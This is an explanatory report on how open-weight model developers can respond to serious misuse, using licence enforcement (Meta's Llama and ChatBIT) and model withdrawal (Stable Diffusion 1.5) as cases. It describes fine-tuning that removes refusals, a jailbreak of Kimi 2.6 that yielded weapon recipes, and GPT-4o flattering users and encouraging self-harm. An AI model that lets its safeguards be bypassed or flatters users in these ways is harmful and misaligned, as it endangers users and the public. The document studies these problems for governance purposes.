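# What open-weight AI developers can do after serious misuse is discovered

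## Why released weights cannot be recalled, and what that leaves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model produces from a given input. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. "Open-weight" is more accurate than the common term "open source", because most developers of these models withhold the training data and training code. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers send requests to it over the internet.

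After someone has used a closed model to do serious harm, its developer can cut off that person's access. The developer of an open-weight model has to use other means, which mostly rely on other people and vary widely in how much harm they can prevent.

### How a copy gets out of reach

Weights are files. A user downloads them, usually from a model hub (a site such as Hugging Face where people upload and download models), and loads them into a program that runs the model. The developer is not involved in running it. The user does not log into an account or send requests through the developer's machines, and the model keeps working if the computer is disconnected from the internet.

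*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three places where people run open models: their own hardware, general cloud services, and hosting companies that specialise in serving models. By default, the developer does not observe use in any of them. But a specialised host knows which models it serves, so the developer can at least ask it to watch for abuse. How much this helps depends partly on the model's size. Many image generators run on a laptop or even a phone. The largest language models need substantial computing power and expertise (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). A misuser who has to rent that computing power deals with a company that might notice the misuse.

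Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, turns a released model into a derivative with new skills or behavior. It can also undo the training that made the original refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Gade and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. The US telecommunications agency NTIA cites this result in *Public Safety*, a chapter on open weights. Tse and colleagues describe how a capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result, which ordinary users can then download without having the skill to make it themselves.

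Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, that after public release "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A hub can delete its copy, which they consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated misuser can still find the model if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot force users to install it.

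Developers on both sides of the argument over open weights agree that released weights cannot be recalled, but they disagree about what follows from that. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and so has a commercial interest in how open and closed models compare, also holds that nobody can withdraw weights after release.

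### What a closed service can do

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have replaced the files on Hugging Face but not the copies people had already downloaded.

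The operator of a closed service can also act against individual users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations using its model Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and weapons work. Anthropic banned accounts, used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, and passed intelligence to authorities and other companies where it saw fit. Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that five of the cases involved researchers doing advanced biology with possible weapons applications. Anthropic based a separate study of cyber misuse on 832 accounts it had banned in the year to March 2026.

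An open-weight developer cannot ban someone from using a downloaded copy, because there is no account to close and no record of use that would identify the misuser. In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's part in the design work. But the finished platform ran on the client's premises with a local language model, so the ban did not affect it.

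The advantage of a closed service is limited, though, because bans come after misuse has begun. In one surveillance operation, Claude complied over many sessions before anyone intervened. In another case, criminals used an access key stolen from a paying customer for about three weeks. A banned user can also switch to another model, including an open-weight one.

### Three kinds of discovery

Serious misuse means using a model to cause or prepare grave harm: making child sexual abuse material (CSAM), breaking into networks, working towards a biological weapon, or producing fake nude images of real people. Spam and ordinary licence breaches fall below that line. A developer without usage records will nearly always learn of serious misuse from outsiders, such as police, researchers, journalists or a hub. Tse and colleagues add indirect signals, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed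 services and checks of derivatives on public hubs. The reports a developer receives fall into three classes, which call for different responses.

Sometimes the misuse discovered is a crime that has already been committed. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic CSAM. Such crimes have victims and perhaps a suspect, and the police can seize a computer that the developer has no way to reach. The developer mostly contributes evidence and technical knowledge. Stopping one offender, however, leaves the model just as available to everyone else.

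Someone may find a dangerous capability in released weights before any known crime. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Mindgard, a security company, used prompts to get around the restrictions on Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to Mindgard, the model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents such as sarin. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published. A test like this proves that the model's refusals fail, but not that the recipes would work or give a poisoner anything new. If the capability is real, every existing copy has it, and a detailed public warning may teach misusers what to ask for. The main advantage of finding it before a known crime is that defenders may still have time to prepare.

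The remaining possibility is that a harmful derivative is in circulation. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the trade term for a model whose owner has removed its tendency to refuse. The number of listings is weak evidence of how many people use these models for harm, since some users want an unrestricted model for lawful research. Still, a derivative on a hub has a web page and an uploader, so the hub has something specific to remove. Kapoor and colleagues drew the same distinction for fake intimate images. They thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image generators, but both feasible and warranted to crack down on versions tuned to make such images.

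One investigation can reveal all of this. For example, police might find an altered model on a suspect's computer, and testers might then learn what else it can do.

### The responses, and a way to compare them

A developer, alone or with others, can:

- end a misuser's licence, so that further use breaches the terms although the files still work;
- withdraw the model by ceasing to distribute it, with a deprecation notice that tells users to move to a replacement;
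- release a detector, which judges whether content came from AI or from a given model, or a guard model, which screens another model's inputs and outputs where someone chooses to run it;
- report the case to police or a child-safety hotline;
- warn governments and the people who defend likely targets;
- support screening at a chokepoint, a step outside the model that a misuser must pass, such as ordering DNA;
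- ask app stores, payment firms or courts to act against services that sell the harmful use;
- carry out a regulator's order to restrict or recall the model.

Most of these need somebody else to do their part, and Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, has published guidance on who should do what. They also differ so much in kind that a common measure helps. A simple one is:

harm averted = reach × stop rate × (1 − replacement)

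Reach is the share of the misuse that the response applies to. The stop rate is the share of the misuse within reach that the response blocks. Replacement is the share of blocked misusers who then succeed with another model or method.

Suppose 40% of the people misusing a derivative get it from one hub, and removing it there stops half of them. That blocks 20% of the misuse. If 60% of those blocked then find a substitute, 40% stay blocked, and the removal averts 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 8%, of the harm. These figures are illustrative, not published estimates. Stopping all of the hub's misusers instead of half would raise the result to 16%. Reducing the share who find a substitute from 60% to 20%, while still stopping half, would have the same effect, but no hub could do that by itself.

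The measure is crude and probably overstates the benefit of some responses. It treats every misuser as equally harmful, but the people a hub can stop tend to be casual misusers. If a few skilled groups do most of the damage and keep their own copies, blocking 8% of misusers may avert much less than 8% of the harm. Two responses that each avert 8% will not avert 16% together if they stop the same people. The measure also leaves out the burden on lawful users, including defenders. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack.

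The measure is too harsh in one respect, because it ignores delay. It counts a lost tool as fully replaced even if the misuser takes a month to find another. During that month, a software company may fix the flaw the misuser meant to exploit, or police may identify a suspect. Delay can therefore be useful even when almost every lost tool is replaced, especially when defenders have a specific task to finish.

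### What the model adds to what misusers already have

A similar issue to replacement arises in the debate over whether to release models in the first place. Kapoor and colleagues argue that analysts should measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines or older software. In their six-step framework, an analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete.

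Their two trial analyses reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had free tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake intimate images. Image editing was old, but open-weight models could be tuned to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the tuned version, people with no skill could use it. The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and needs redoing for current models. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing a data theft in which AI agents did nearly all of the work.

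The answer also depends on what a released model is compared with. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model and about level with open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The small gap with the closed model is not very reassuring, because the operator of a closed service can monitor and ban its users. But the similar scores of the other open-weight models suggest that a misuser who lost access to gpt-oss-120b could have switched to one of them.

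Low marginal risk therefore implies high replacement, so a response aimed at that one model will prevent little harm. Replacement can also be high for a model that adds a great deal to what misusers can do. Withdrawing such a model may achieve little, because misusers can replace the official download with another copy of the same file. Responses that work regardless of which copy the misuser has are more promising, such as fixing vulnerable software or refusing a DNA order.

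Marginal risk can mislead as a guide because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. If ten releases in a row each raised some risk by 2% over the previous level, the total would rise by about 22%, though no single developer would have added much. A similar problem arises after misuse is discovered. If several developers offer similar models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change little while the others remain available. If they all withdrew their models together, fewer misusers could switch to a similar one, at least among those who had not yet saved a copy.

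## Ending a licence: Meta's Llama and Chinese military researchers

A licence sets out what people may do with a released model. If someone breaks its terms, the developer may be able to end their permission to use the model and, if they keep using it, ask a court to intervene. Meta appeared to have grounds for this in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool on its Llama model.

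### The ChatBIT case

Pomfret and Pang's Reuters report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), described a paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions. Two of these come under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The team had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights to create ChatBIT, which was meant to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command.

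It is unclear how much the PLA gained from ChatBIT. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. They had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Meta had an interest in playing the matter down, but the evidence that ChatBIT was useful is also weak. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, at military questions, but the ChatBIT team ran that comparison itself, and Vicuna-13B dates from March 2023.

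Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that "any use of our models by the People's Liberation Army is unauthorized" and that it broke Meta's acceptable use policy. Pomfret and Pang reported no termination notice or lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reports that Meta approved US military use of Llama three days later, on 4 November. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the companies involved. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models to US Defence Agencies and Contractors* explains that Meta made this an exception to its ban on military use and extended it to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg did not mention ChatBIT, so it is unclear whether the Reuters report affected the timing.

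It is also unclear which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, the date given in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement 2023*. Cheung describes the base model as Llama-13B from early 2023 but also as "based on Llama 2". If ChatBIT came from the first Llama, which Meta released for research and non-commercial use, Meta would have to rely on those earlier terms and not on the military ban in the Llama 2 licence.

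Other Chinese projects leave less doubt. Cheung reports that researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence group, used Llama 2 to plan how to jam enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised their jamming scores by roughly 25 to 31%. Researchers at an institute under Norinco, an arms manufacturer, studied using Llama 2 to control simulated troops.

### What the Llama licence allows Meta to do

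Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* applies to anyone who clicks to accept it or uses or distributes any part of the model. It lets them use, copy, alter and redistribute Llama 2 worldwide for free. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include a copy of the agreement. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out need separate permission from Meta.

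In return, users must obey the law, including trade controls, and follow the acceptable use policy. They may not use Llama 2, or allow others to use it, for many purposes, including warfare, espionage, weapons development, terrorism, child exploitation, malware and fraud. A company that runs Llama for customers is therefore in breach itself if it knowingly serves a forbidden use.

If a user breaches any term, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the "Llama Materials" and stop using them. Misuse does not end the licence automatically. That happens only if a user sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the user's intellectual property. Meta can end the agreement only with a user who is in breach, so users who had kept to the terms would still have their licences even if another group did harm or Meta withdrew the model from distribution.

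The duty to delete has two further weaknesses. The licence gives Meta no right to inspect a user's computers, so Meta would have to take the user's word that the files were gone. The duty also may not clearly cover derivatives. The agreement defines the Llama Materials as Llama 2, its documentation and "any portion thereof", but elsewhere it mentions derivative works separately and lets users own the changes they make. Meta could argue that a fine-tuned model still contains a portion of Llama 2, which seems to describe the technology accurately, but a defendant could point to the separate mention of derivative works. ChatBIT is a derivative, so Meta would have to win that argument before it could demand that the researchers delete it.

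Meta has since changed the licence, but not in ways that would help much here. With Llama 3.1, it dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other language models, according to *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still require licensees to follow the use policy. A later licence, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, keeps the same clause on termination and deletion.

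### Licences that forbid no uses

Many developers give up the option of ending a licence over misuse when they release a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences, borrowed from open-source software, let people use a work for any purpose as long as they keep the required notices. Apache 2.0 also makes its copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. A developer could object under either licence if someone removed the notices, but not if that person used the model to plan a cyberattack. Releasing the next version under stricter terms would not withdraw the permission already given for the old one.

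OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats this as an advantage for governments, which can run the model on isolated classified networks without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. A criminal group can also run the model without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people obtain and modify a model but restrict harmful uses, and anyone who releases a derivative must keep the restrictions, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). Google took a similar approach with its open-weight Gemma 2 models, releasing the code under Apache 2.0 but the weights under its own terms, with a separate Prohibited Use Policy. Those terms also govern models derived from Gemma, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026)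 notes. Under RAIL or Gemma terms, as under Meta's, the developer can act against a user who puts the model to a forbidden use.

A developer can treat a misuse as a breach of its use policy only if the policy prohibits it, and prohibited uses vary widely between developers. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. Stability AI, which develops image generators, listed more than 45 prohibited uses. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had a much shorter list for its Falcon 180B model, covering harm to minors, disinformation and harassment. Only six of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited content related to weapons, although many policies also banned illegal content in general.

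*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a 2026 position paper, found that 61.4% of the top 500 models on Hugging Face had permissive licences, which give the developer no term to invoke against a harmful use. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use, and 3.4% were Gemma models under Google's policy.

Even if a developer's licence is strict, users who lose access to its model can switch to one with a permissive licence. If Meta had somehow forced the ChatBIT team to give up Llama, the team could have switched without anyone's permission to Qwen2.5-14B, a Chinese model of about the same size that Alibaba released under Apache 2.0.

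### What enforcement requires

A developer can enforce a licence only against someone it can identify. The ChatBIT researchers put their names on a paper, but people who make CSAM or malware have strong reasons to stay anonymous. Meta's download page on Hugging Face asks for contact details, but someone planning to misuse the model can give false ones or get a copy from somebody else.

The developer also needs a court whose orders the misuser has reason to obey. Meta's licence gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction over disputes about it. A California judge might order the Academy of Military Science to delete ChatBIT, but could not send anyone to China to check, and the academy could claim the immunity that American law gives foreign states. A defendant with American offices, customers or bank accounts would have more reason to obey.

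Even in a favourable court, it is uncertain what right Meta would be enforcing. One possibility is a contractual right. A contract binds people who agreed to it, and Meta's licence treats use of the model as agreement. A court might not accept that for someone who got a renamed copy from a stranger and never saw the terms. If the user clearly did agree, Meta would still have to prove a loss to win substantial damages, or persuade the court to order the user to stop. Most of the harm falls on the victims of the misuse, who are not parties to the contract.

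Copyright would be more useful, because it applies even to people who never agreed to the licence. After a licence ended, each new copy of the model could infringe the developer's copyright. But nobody can be confident that copyright protects weights. American law requires a human author. Source code qualifies because programmers write it, whereas an automated process produces weights. Engineers choose the training data, the model's design and the settings, but not the value of any individual weight. A developer could reply that a photographer owns the copyright in a picture without placing each dot. That comparison is weakened by the fact that a photographer can largely foresee the picture, while an engineer cannot foresee the weights. Trade secrecy is not an alternative, because the developer has published the weights.

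The law on derivatives is also unclear. Some developers release models under Creative Commons licences, which were designed for creative works. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a case study of Central Kurdish speech models, points out that no court has decided what counts as a derivative of a model under these licences. Meta's lawyers seem to have allowed for legal uncertainty, since the Llama 2 licence covers Meta's "intellectual property or other rights" in the model and so does not depend entirely on copyright.

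Enforcing a licence also costs money. Klyman wrote in April 2024 that nobody had legally tested the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licences, and that few people would be paid to enforce them. Stanford researchers assessed ten leading developers in 2023 and found that only three disclosed how they enforced their use policies. Governments have not pressed developers very hard to enforce them. According to Klyman, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies but not to enforce them.

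In the ChatBIT case, Meta could identify the misusers, so its response could reach them. But a PLA institute had little reason to obey, so probably almost none of them would have stopped using Llama. Nearly all who did stop would have switched to another model. A lawsuit might have publicised Meta's objection, but Montgomery's statement to Reuters did that without the expense of going to court.

### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

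Fine-tuning carries a model's abilities into the derivative but does not carry over its licence, so whoever uploads the derivative has to restate the restrictions on its page. In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often the restrictions remain visible.

The researchers catalogued 2,142,823 public models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They then used a program to search each model's licence for limits on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences, 96% of the licences it flagged had such limits, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them. The researchers selected 1,916 original models with these restrictions and traced their descendants for up to ten generations, 133,812 models in all.

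The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 generations, so only about a fifth would show one after three generations. Xu and colleagues also checked whether an outsider could work out from public information what terms applied. This was possible for 38% of first-generation derivatives. The share exceeded half at some points between the second and fourth generations, but fell to 26% by the sixth and 9% by the seventh. The main obstacle was missing licence information.

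Some of the loss happens when people merge models, combining the weights of several into one. Merged models ended up with a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when only some of their parent models had restrictions, compared with 4.5% when all did. The gap is small, and differences in the models' ages may explain part of it.

Software loses its licence terms somewhat differently. Xu and colleagues studied Python packages, which refer to other packages by name instead of absorbing them. They scored how strict the licences were, starting from packages with a score of 1. The average fell to 0.42 after two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. The explicit references make it possible to trace a package back to its source.

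A missing licence label does not cancel a legal duty, and Xu and colleagues say that they measured public evidence, not legal force. But it does make a contract claim harder, because someone who downloads a fourth-generation derivative with no licence on its page can plausibly say that they never agreed to Meta's terms.

Hubs could help keep licence terms traceable. Xu and colleagues simulated two rules a hub might enforce, treating a generation of models as untraceable once outsiders could determine the terms for fewer than 20% of them. Without any new rule, that happened at the seventh generation. A rule that derivatives inherit their parents' restrictions did not change this when the hub enforced it for fewer than half of the models with missing information, partly because many of those models had no labelled ancestor to inherit from. Requiring a licence declaration for every model, with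 restrictions as the default, worked better. When the hub enforced that rule for half of the unlabelled models, terms became untraceable at 8.5 generations on average. Enforcing it for three-quarters raised the average to 19.8, though results at that level varied widely between simulations.

### Where a licence still has some force

The best argument for use restrictions is that most users, unlike the PLA, may follow them. Klyman argues that restrictions can discourage misuse even without enforcement, because most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may comply with a clear policy. Companies also have lawyers, reputations and assets that a court can reach. Meta's exception for American defence contractors is some evidence that companies comply, because contractors who were ignoring the ban would have had little need for an exception. The evidence is modest, since the announcement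 also served to promote Llama to the government.

Some of the people who comply with the terms are researchers who deliberately provoke harmful behaviour to find a model's faults. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave these researchers a comprehensive exemption. More than 350 people signed an open letter asking for one. A use policy without an exemption may discourage the people who could discover a dangerous capability early, while doing little to stop criminals.

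Licences are more useful against intermediaries. Developers often sign separate contracts with the cloud companies and specialised hosts that offer their models, and Klyman notes that these contracts frequently restrict how the models can be used. A host can close a customer's account. If the host refuses, the developer can end its permission to offer the model, which a company that earns money from serving Llama has a reason to avoid. Tse and colleagues also expect most practical oversight to happen on hosting platforms.

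A licence can also support a request to a hub to remove a harmful derivative. Suppose someone tunes Llama 2 to write malware and uploads the result without the licence. Meta can report the missing agreement, which the hub can easily verify without testing whether the malware works. If weights have copyright protection, the hub has a further incentive to act, because American law shields hosts from liability when they promptly remove infringing files after a valid notice. If weights lack that protection, Meta can still complain about the breach, but the hub faces less legal risk if it ignores the complaint. For a model under MIT or Apache 2.0, the developer would have to ask the hub to act under the hub's own rules.

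As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 30% of the misuse of a Llama derivative takes place on commercial hosts, that the hosts stop half of it after Meta complains, and that half of the blocked users find a substitute. Meta's complaints would then prevent 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 7.5%, of the misuse. Not all of that reduction would be due to the licence, because a host can often close the same accounts under its own terms of service.

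## Withdrawing a model: Stable Diffusion 1.5

A developer can stop distributing its own model by deleting the files from its page on a model hub, without having to identify a misuser or win a court case. The AI company Runway did this in August 2024 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that offenders had been using to make CSAM.

### From release to removal

Runway released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, explains that Runway built on earlier work with a research group in Munich, using computing power from the company Stability AI. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c recorded that Stability AI first asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property, then withdrew the request. The model's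 licence, a form of RAIL, gave users irrevocable permission to redistribute it if they kept to the terms.

In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint study by Thorn and the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported that offenders were using the model and warned that generated images would soon be indistinguishable from photographs. Six months later, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported CSAM in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion captioned links to web images. Runway had used part of this list to train Stable Diffusion 1.5.

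Thiel mostly compared hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, with databases of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also match a slightly altered copy. He then looked for images that closely resembled the matches and used classifiers to find material missing from the databases. The researchers did not view the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to an American hotline, and a Canadian child-protection centre confirmed them where possible.

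The search found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them (404 Media, *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*). The researchers thought the validated figure was probably "a significant undercount" (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023). They had examined about 32 million entries, well under 1% of the list.

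The finding does not establish that these images gave the model its ability to make CSAM. According to Thorn, a model can learn to do this directly from abuse images, or by combining what it learns from adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. The Stanford researchers thought the abuse images probably had some influence, but not necessarily a drastic one. A version trained without them might therefore still have been dangerous.

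LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, withdrew it on 19 December 2023 and described the withdrawal as temporary (LAION, 2023). It published a cleaned version on 30 August 2024, after checking the list against more than 16 million hashes and removing 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). LAION calls that number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only material that its partner organisations already knew about, because a hash list cannot identify an abuse image that nobody has reported.

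LAION also let people repair old copies of the dataset by comparing them with the new version and deleting any entries it no longer contained. LAION had removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, so the comparison would not reveal which ones linked to abuse images. A model can't be repaired this way, because the influence of one training image is spread across many weights. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the image.

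Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face the day before LAION's re-release. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked Runway days earlier why the model was still available. Thorn thought such outreach probably prompted the removal but could not confirm it. The model had stayed up for eight months after the LAION-5B finding and 14 months after the first report of misuse.

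### The copies that remained

Thorn found no similar removal on GitHub or on Civitai, a hub for image models. On Hugging Face, users posted replacements for Runway's page. flishh labelled a copy as a mirror of the "now deprecated" original in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, and ZXC172 described theirs as an archival re-upload in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*.

Companies also kept versions available. In September 2025, a year after the removal, Hugging Face still listed Apple's *coreml-stable-diffusion-v1-5*, a conversion for Apple devices, and OpenVINO's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-fp16-ov*, a conversion for Intel's OpenVINO software. The commercial host DeepInfra also still listed the model. These companies were easy to identify, had legal departments and had reputations to protect, so they were probably the easiest distributors to persuade to remove the model.

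Derivatives are a larger problem. Thorn reported in November 2024 that offenders on the dark web most often used versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on adult pornography. Hobbyists and informal groups, not companies, generally made these versions. Each is usually a complete set of weights, so it works without the original. Some offenders also use LoRAs trained on CSAM. A LoRA is a small add-on file that adjusts a base model, and it works as well with a mirrored copy of that model as with Runway's.

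### What withdrawal and a deprecation notice change

Withdrawal most immediately affects the many programs that download a model from a fixed address on a hub. Once Runway deleted its page, a new installation that used Runway's address would fail, while one with the files already saved could continue. In the Hugging Face discussion *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people to use another model or source. A programmer could often restore the old behaviour by replacing Runway's address with a mirror's.

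Withdrawal also makes the model somewhat harder to find. Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* page had about 11,200 likes shortly before its removal. A new mirror starts with none, so it probably looks less trustworthy and appears lower in lists sorted by popularity. However, anyone can still search for the model's name, which appears in old tutorials.

A deprecation notice can influence whether people use a model. A company that keeps a list of approved software can respond by removing the model from the list, and its engineers can choose something else for new projects. But if the developer leaves the files up, anyone who ignores the notice can still download them.

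Runway described its models as old and poorly maintained, so a company reading the statement would not learn that it should delete its copies or stop serving them to customers. A more useful notice would describe the misuse without explaining how to produce the harmful material, give the hashes of the affected files so that companies can search for them, list known derivatives that lawful users may have installed, and recommend a replacement.

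### Why a safer version does not spread by itself

Since a developer cannot push an update to downloaded weights, each user has to find the new model, download it and check that it suits their purpose. The same prompt may produce a different picture, which is a nuisance for a business that wants consistent results. People who made derivatives have to repeat their training on the new model, and LoRAs made for the old one may not work with it.

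Users could move to a more restricted model as early as November 2022, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, a month after version 1.5. The company had filtered sexual images out of the new model's training data more strictly. In the Hugging Face discussion about version 1.5, a user had predicted that such restrictions would mean "fewer people deciding to upgrade". A year later, Thiel's report still called 1.5 the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", and attributed this to users' dissatisfaction with the later, more filtered versions.

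This is good evidence that people who want explicit images will not choose a model that is worse at making them, but it is weaker evidence about everyone else. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that interprets prompts, so prompts and add-ons that had worked with 1.5 often did not work with it. Users could have stayed with 1.5 for that reason alone. And because Runway was still offering 1.5, the episode cannot show how many lawful users would have moved if it had disappeared.

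Download figures from before and after the 2024 removal might have answered that question, but nobody seems to have published them. Figures for Runway's page alone would be misleading, because downloads there necessarily fell to zero. A proper count would include downloads of mirrors, conversions and derivatives, but would still miss copies shared privately.

In June 2023, less than 1% of the CSAM files Thorn sampled from offender communities were photorealistic AI images. In a later sample, the share was around 1%. Among the AI-generated images, the share that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%. Thorn published the later figures less than three months after Runway removed the model, which was too soon to judge the removal's effect. The 1% share also depends on how much other CSAM was circulating, so it does not measure the number of AI images.

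### Two faster withdrawals

Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5 nearly two years after its release, when copies were already widespread. Microsoft has twice withdrawn a model much sooner. In April 2024, its researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model, and deleted it within hours because they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. People had already downloaded it and reuploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The hosting company OctoAI kept offering the model and ran its own toxicity test.

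The WizardLM-2 case only shows whether a withdrawn model can be contained, because Microsoft withdrew it over a missed procedure rather than known misuse. VibeVoice, Microsoft's text-to-speech model, is closer to the Stable Diffusion case. Microsoft (2025) released it on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, the company removed the code and announced that it had found people using the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not specify the uses. A programmer, brenth82, published a copy in *ViPodspeak* to keep the code available, and other users uploaded the weights to Hugging Face again.

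In December, Microsoft released a smaller replacement, VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B. To reduce the risk of deepfakes, it supplied the voices in a processed format and asked anyone who wanted a custom voice to contact its team, according to a copy of Microsoft's 2025 project page. This restriction is sensible for ordinary users, who mostly need a pleasant voice, but someone who wants to imitate a particular person has a reason to keep the August version.

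Both cases suggest that the developer of a popular model cannot rely on withdrawing it quickly enough to stop copies from spreading. Copies of WizardLM-2 spread within a few hours. Early withdrawal may still reduce the number of derivatives and products that people build on a model, but neither case provides figures on that.

### Whom a withdrawal stops

Ordinary users tend to use the model that a tutorial or program offers them. If it disappears, many will switch to the next one offered, especially if it produces better pictures. Withdrawing a model can prevent some harm this way, because a company that stops using Stable Diffusion 1.5 also stops offering it to customers who might abuse it. Some casual misusers also follow defaults and may give up when a link fails.

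Withdrawing the model does very little to stop determined misusers, who have other copies or prefer derivatives that never depended on Runway's page. The police may still be able to prosecute these misusers.

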